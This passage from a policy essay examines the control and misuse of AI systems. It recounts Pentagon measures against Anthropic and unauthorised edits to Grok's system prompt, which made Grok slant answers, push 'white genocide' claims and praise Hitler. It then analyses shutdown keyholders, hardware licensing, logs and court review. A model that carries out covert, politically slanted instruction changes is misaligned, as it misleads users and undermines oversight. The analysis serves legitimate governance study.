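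The restriction also divides power in an unusual way. Anthropic sets the rule when it trains the model, but no longer controls what triggers it once the Pentagon runs the model. The Pentagon can't easily remove a refusal itself unless it has the weights and permission to retrain them, but it can test the model, reject it or buy another. This gave it considerable power as a customer even before Hegseth used the supply-chain laws.

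Anthropic was able to go to court, where it has had mixed results. It won a preliminary order in California on 26 March, but on 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation during the case. Anthropic says the Pentagon's action has cost it billions of dollars in business. A smaller supplier that could not survive six months of litigation might have accepted the contract term, and then no court would have examined the government's reasons.

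### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI needed no law or contract to change what Grok told people. Grok answers users on X, Musk's social network, as well as in its own app. Part of its behaviour comes from a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company places before each user's question. An employee with access can change the prompt in minutes, without retraining the model, and the change can affect every conversation that uses it.

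In February 2025, users who asked Grok to reveal its instructions found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line without approval and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after complaints.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions, including some about sport. Users noticed within hours because the replies made no sense. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change broke its policies but did not name the person responsible. Musk had made similar claims, which led to suspicion but doesn't prove that he ordered the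 change.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Publication lets outsiders compare one version of the instructions with the next. It wouldn't reveal a political preference that xAI had trained into the model's weights.

In a third episode, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI deleted posts and removed that instruction. On 12 July it apologised and blamed a software update that was active for 16 hours. It said old instructions had made Grok imitate the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones. The episode embarrassed xAI, so it looks more like recklessness than an attempt to spread a chosen message.

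xAI held every relevant power in these episodes. It wrote the instructions, decided when to change them, operated the service and kept the records that would show who had done what. Its own policies were the only rule it accused anyone of breaking. Users could complain or leave, but they had nobody outside the company to whom they could appeal a change of instructions.

xAI describes the February and May changes as misuse by employees. The February instruction also protected Musk, the company's owner, from criticism, so it would fit a charge of abuse if he or someone acting for him had approved it. No public evidence establishes that either did. An approved change would not have broken xAI's rules, so the company's new review process protects users against a rogue employee but not against its leadership.

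### How much three cases can establish

None of these cases involved a mandatory control in a chip. The Commerce Department had to rely on Anthropic's staff to disable Fable and Mythos, and the company could publish its objections as it complied. Hegseth had to persuade or frighten other companies into leaving Anthropic. A licence office whose decisions took effect inside the chip would need less cooperation from companies, so it may be able to do more than these cases suggest. The danger may also be smaller than they suggest, because a law that created the office could include conditions and appeals that export law did not provide in June.

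Three well-known disputes can't show how often people abuse control over AI systems. Two involve the same company and the same administration, and all three became public because someone noticed and objected. If a provider quietly accepts an official's demand, there is no comparable dispute to study, and a subtler change to Grok's instructions than the one in May might have gone unnoticed.

The cases show that governments and companies can exert control over AI systems before any mandate for built-in controls exists. Officials used export and procurement laws that Congress had written with other threats in mind, and xAI used ordinary access to its own software. In each case the effects came within hours or days, while an explanation or a court ruling came later, if at all. The motives of the people involved are much less certain. Two courts interpreted overlapping evidence about Hegseth's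 motives differently, the Commerce Department never published a full account of its concern, and the only detailed account of who changed Grok's instructions comes from xAI.

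## How the power of those who hold the controls could be limited

Anyone who holds a built-in control could misuse it unless the law or the technology stops them. The main proposed safeguards address different kinds of misuse.

| Limit | Abuse it makes harder | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several keyholders | Misuse by one corrupt official or a thief with one key | All the keyholders obey the same superior |
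| Rules fixed in advance | Function creep and favouritism | The rules miss a new danger |
| Open designs | Hidden functions in a chip | Officials refuse licences for improper reasons |
| Public logs | Secret or selective use | Officials threaten people without using the control |
| Expiry dates | Emergency measures that become permanent | Renewal becomes routine |
| Notice and reasons | Arbitrary orders | Officials give a false reason or claim secrecy |
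| Prompt review by a court | Unlawful orders and retaliation | Judges trust the government too much or rule too late |

### Approval by several keyholders

Under "k of n" approval, n people or organisations each hold a key, and the control acts only when at least k of them have signed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by nineteen experts, suggests a shared "start switch" for AI and cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. Devices called permissive action links keep a weapon locked until several authorised people unlock it.

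Suppose five organisations hold the keys to a shutdown system, and each independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. If one of them held the only key, the chance of a wrongful order would be 10%. If three of the five must sign an order, a wrongful one would need at least three corrupt organisations. There are ten ways to choose three organisations out of five, so the chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the chances that four or five are corrupt gives 0.86%. If all five must sign, the chance of a wrongful order is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

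A high threshold also blocks justified orders. Now suppose the holders are honest, but each has a 10% chance of being unavailable in an emergency.

| Signatures needed | Chance that corrupt holders can issue a wrongful order | Chance that absent holders block a justified order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

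Three of five does better than a single keyholder on both counts, since a single keyholder would fail 10% of the time either way.

Software can easily check whether enough keyholders have signed an order. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test with three keyholders who could halt AI agents. The software rejected all 1,000 orders that had one signature when two were necessary, and all 1,000 that had two when three were necessary. It also caught attempts to count one person's key twice. But software cannot detect whether three different keys belong to people who take orders from the same minister.

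If all five holders answer to one government, and that government has a 10% chance of wanting a wrongful shutdown, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 10% whether the law requires one signature or five. Even a small shared weakness matters more than the number of signatures required. A 2% chance that something corrupts all five holders at once raises the risk from 0.86% to 2.8% when three of the five must sign, and from 0.001% to 2% when all five must sign. The shared weakness could also be technical, such as a flaw in the device where all five store their keys, or in software that signs routine requests for all of them.

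### When withholding a signature stops a chip

An operating licence reverses the problem, because the chip needs signatures to keep running. If k of n holders must approve each renewal, any n − k + 1 of them can stop the chip by withholding approval. If all five holders must sign, any one of them can stop it, and there is a 41% chance that at least one is corrupt and could do so. If any one signature is enough, the chip stops only if all five refuse, and the chance of a wrongful stop falls to 0.001%. But then there is a 41% chance that a corrupt holder could keep a forbidden project running.

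*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says that shared control spreads power, because nobody can start a risky project alone, but also gives enormous power to everyone with a veto. The report adds that veto holders need to know enough about a training run to judge it, although some details may be trade secrets. A veto holder who doesn't get that information can only trust the applicant or refuse.

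The right threshold depends on whether wrongly granting or wrongly refusing approval would be worse. Licences for chips that hospitals rely on should be easy to renew, while a rare and very large training run could reasonably require approval from nearly everyone.

### Verification, fixed rules or discretion

FlexHEG, the sealed device with a second processor that checks an AI chip's work, could support agreements of very different strictness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third report on the design, compares three such agreements.

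In a verification-only system, the devices produce signed evidence that each state is following agreed standards, but they block nothing. A state that cheats faces retaliation, probably including the end of the agreement. Aarne and Petrie argue that this would add little to a government's power over its citizens, because users would know what they were verifying and could refuse an illegal demand. That holds only where refusing is safe, since a government that can imprison people for refusing will usually get the evidence it demands.

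Under a fixed ruleset, the devices enforce the rules themselves, for instance by blocking the training of a model above a certain size unless it passes safety tests. No official decides individual cases, so it is hard to single out one newspaper or company. A state also can't leave the system suddenly, because it can't rewrite the rules alone. But the rules can cover only what a processor can check, and *Resourced Authority* points out that a processor can't check whether a result was harmful.

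Under discretionary enforcement, an authority decides case by case, usually by granting or refusing a licence for a particular device. This can deal with situations that no rule describes, but it is the easiest of the three to abuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence signed by any one of several major states, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused. A hospital cut off by its own government could then get a licence from another state, but a smuggler could also get one from a friendly government. The arrangement therefore works only against dangers that all the signing states want to prevent.

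Aarne and Petrie lean towards verification where it is sufficient, partly because a state could gain less by cheating than it could under a ruleset. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state gains from cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74% (1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9)). Under verification, the other side can respond as soon as it detects the cheating, which keeps the cheating state's advantage small. Under a ruleset, a state that had secretly learned to defeat its own devices could race ahead while its rival's devices still followed the rules.

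The 74% depends heavily on how much governments want to win. If winning were worth 2, cheating would pay above 56%.

### Sharing control between states

The first FlexHEG report, by Petrie and colleagues, leaves open who would set the rules. The options range from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small group of "approvers", each a major state or bloc, would set them. Manufacturers would put the approvers' public keys into every device, and all the approvers would have to sign each change to the rules. Smaller states could share an approver.

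Requiring every approver to agree prevents one state from turning the rules against another, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. A supermajority vote would be faster, but a coalition could then write a rule that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country. Major states would therefore insist on enough votes to block changes. Aarne and Petrie put that number at n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass a change, but this is one too few. With five votes and a threshold of three, two objectors cannot stop the other three.

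Each version of the rules would expire, for example after three months, so that owners had to install the next one. If the approvers couldn't agree on a new version, every device would lock down, so one approver could coerce the others by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current version. With three approvers, two could still threaten the third. If a single signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Attestation would reveal which version a device was running, but the state could claim that some devices had gone missing.

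Another protection is to make updates optional. Owners would then install only updates that gave them more freedom. No later government could impose intrusive rules through an update, but nobody could make owners fix a loophole either. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a compromise in which up-to-date devices would not work with outdated ones and would not, for instance, send them the most advanced models. They are unsure whether this would persuade enough owners to update.

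States also have to trust the device itself. An open design lets outside experts look for hidden functions, but they can miss a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They propose that designers from rival states justify every choice to each other, or that two blocs each build a processor for the same device. The device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. This would prevent either bloc from using a backdoor to get around the rules, but each could still stop the device by making its own processor give a different output, which would again give it a veto.

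### An emergency that the rules did not foresee

In Petrie's example of a sudden danger, a leading developer discovers that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can develop biological weapons. Suppose five states have agreed only to cap computation, and this method stays below the cap.

With verification only, each government could order its own developers to stop, as fast as its law allowed. Developers elsewhere could continue without breaking the agreement, and the devices might be unable to recognise the method.

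Under a fixed ruleset, the work could continue until all five states had signed new rules. If each had an independent 10% chance of objecting, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would object. Even if they all agreed immediately, devices that had just installed the old rules could keep running them for up to three months.

With weekly licences, a single authority could stop the work within a week, on evidence nobody else had seen. If any one of the five states could renew the licence, a state that wanted the work to continue could keep it going.

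States could reduce these problems by agreeing on an emergency procedure in advance. For example, three of the five might be able to restrict all devices for 14 days to the computations that their baseline ruleset always allows. Hospitals could keep using approved models during that time. The normal rules would then return unless all five had agreed on new ones. However, the devices would have to check for such an order every few days. Aarne and Petrie also expect this kind of baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions.

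Domestic law sometimes combines rules and discretion in a similar way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that the EU's AI Act sets a computation threshold but lets the European Commission update it without a full vote in Parliament. The Commission can correct an outdated threshold without gaining the power to choose which companies the threshold applies to.

### Public logs and expiry dates

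A public log would list every use of a control. Each entry could contain a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so that anyone with an earlier copy could tell if someone deleted or altered an entry. Chips could also reject any licence or stop order that came without proof that it was in the log.

This works well for stop orders. A refused renewal is harder to record because it produces no signature, so applicants would need to log their requests as well. Everyone could then see when a request had gone unanswered for several days. The log would still not record informal pressure, such as an official telephoning a cloud company and mentioning its next renewal. It could also reveal how many chips a company owns, so some details might have to stay confidential for a time.

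The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require a report to Congress, but that report would not replace a public log. Under the bill, freedom-of-information laws would not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit, so the public might see little of the evidence.

Expiry dates are meant to stop emergency measures from becoming permanent. Elem and Talmon (2026) note in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* that Israel has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. One reason is that other legal provisions may depend on the declaration and would lapse with it. Requiring a larger majority for later extensions can make routine renewal harder. In South Africa, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by a majority the first time and by at least 60% after that.

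Officials lose an expiring emergency power if they do nothing, but a licence office can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. A law could make refusals expire too, so that the office would have to renew the licence after, say, 14 days unless a court had confirmed the refusal.

### Hearings, proof and compensation

A hearing before an order can prevent a mistake, but it can also delay the response to a fast-moving danger. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to give a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before fining it, but not before ordering a shutdown. The company can appeal a shutdown order only after it is issued. The need for speed may justify this for the first few days, but the bill keeps the same arrangement for as long as the order lasts.

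After the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, Rozenshtein argued that if the government is going to switch such models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process.

A final ruling can take a long time. Techdirt reports that the California court ruled that the Pentagon should have heard Anthropic before the designation. That ruling came almost six months after the designation, although a preliminary order had protected the company for most of that time.

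When the evidence is unclear, the burden of proof can decide the case. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* reports that in April the Washington court refused to suspend the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic because the company had not shown that the balance of harm was in its favour. The court had not yet considered whether the designation was lawful. A shutdown law could instead put the burden on the government, so that an order would lapse after seven days unless officials persuaded a judge that the danger was real. Some justified orders would then lapse because the evidence was secret or incomplete. Judges could reduce that risk by accepting weaker evidence in the first weeks and requiring stronger evidence for a longer shutdown.

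The Washington court also accepted that Anthropic's financial losses were irreparable, because the company could not recover damages from the government even if it won. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't provide for compensation either. If a company earned $5 billion a year from an AI system, a mistaken seven-day shutdown would cost it about $96 million in revenue.

Compensation would help companies survive mistaken orders and give the government a reason to check its evidence, though taxpayers would pay rather than the official who signed the order. The prospect of paying compensation might also make officials hesitate in a real emergency. A law could limit this hesitation by covering only direct losses from orders that a court finds unjustified. Hospitals and other users would need their own right to claim, because they can suffer harm even when the company is at fault.

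### Speed and restraint

Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, provide some evidence about emergency powers. Many have controls that can freeze an account or halt the whole network. Depending on the system, these can be triggered by a fixed group of keyholders, a council or a vote of the members. Elem and Talmon examined 705 attacks and found that the time it took to contain the damage varied with who could trigger the controls. Narrow measures, such as freezing particular accounts, contained attacks at least as successfully as broad ones, and their median containment time was slightly shorter.

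Officials may therefore be able to act quickly against a dangerous AI system while leaving most users alone. The comparison is imperfect, because a stolen coin is easier to identify than a dangerous task hidden among millions of requests.

In one of the cases, thieves attacked Cetus, a cryptocurrency exchange on the Sui blockchain, in May 2025. A small group quickly froze $162 million in stolen assets, and a wider vote on how to recover the money came later.

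An AI shutdown law could work similarly. Any two of five keyholders could suspend a model for three days, but four would have to sign to extend the suspension. With the same 10% risks as before, the chance of having enough corrupt holders to suspend a model would be 8.1%, but the chance of having enough to extend a suspension would be only 0.05%. Absent holders would almost never block the initial suspension. They could block a justified extension 8.1% of the time, though the others would have three days to find them.

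### Limits that a government could repeal

A government with a majority in parliament could repeal expiry dates, close the public log, or remove the right to go to court. Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors suggest putting limits on chip rules into constitutions, which are usually harder to change than ordinary laws. Even constitutional limits would not protect anyone if the government ignored court rulings.

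Limits built into hardware can outlast a change in the law. If a device accepts new rules only when several states have signed them, one parliament cannot remove that requirement from devices already in use. Its government would have to break into the devices or obtain the foreign signatures. It could also order new chips without the limit, and Aarne and Petrie accept that a state able to make its own chips could leave an agreement this way. But replacing the old chips would take time, and other states could respond in the meantime.

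Foreign keyholders could not stop a government from using force against its own people. They might keep signing licences for a cloud company that served an opposition newspaper, but the government could make those licences illegal or send the police to disconnect the company's machines. The government would then at least need the cooperation of people who could refuse.
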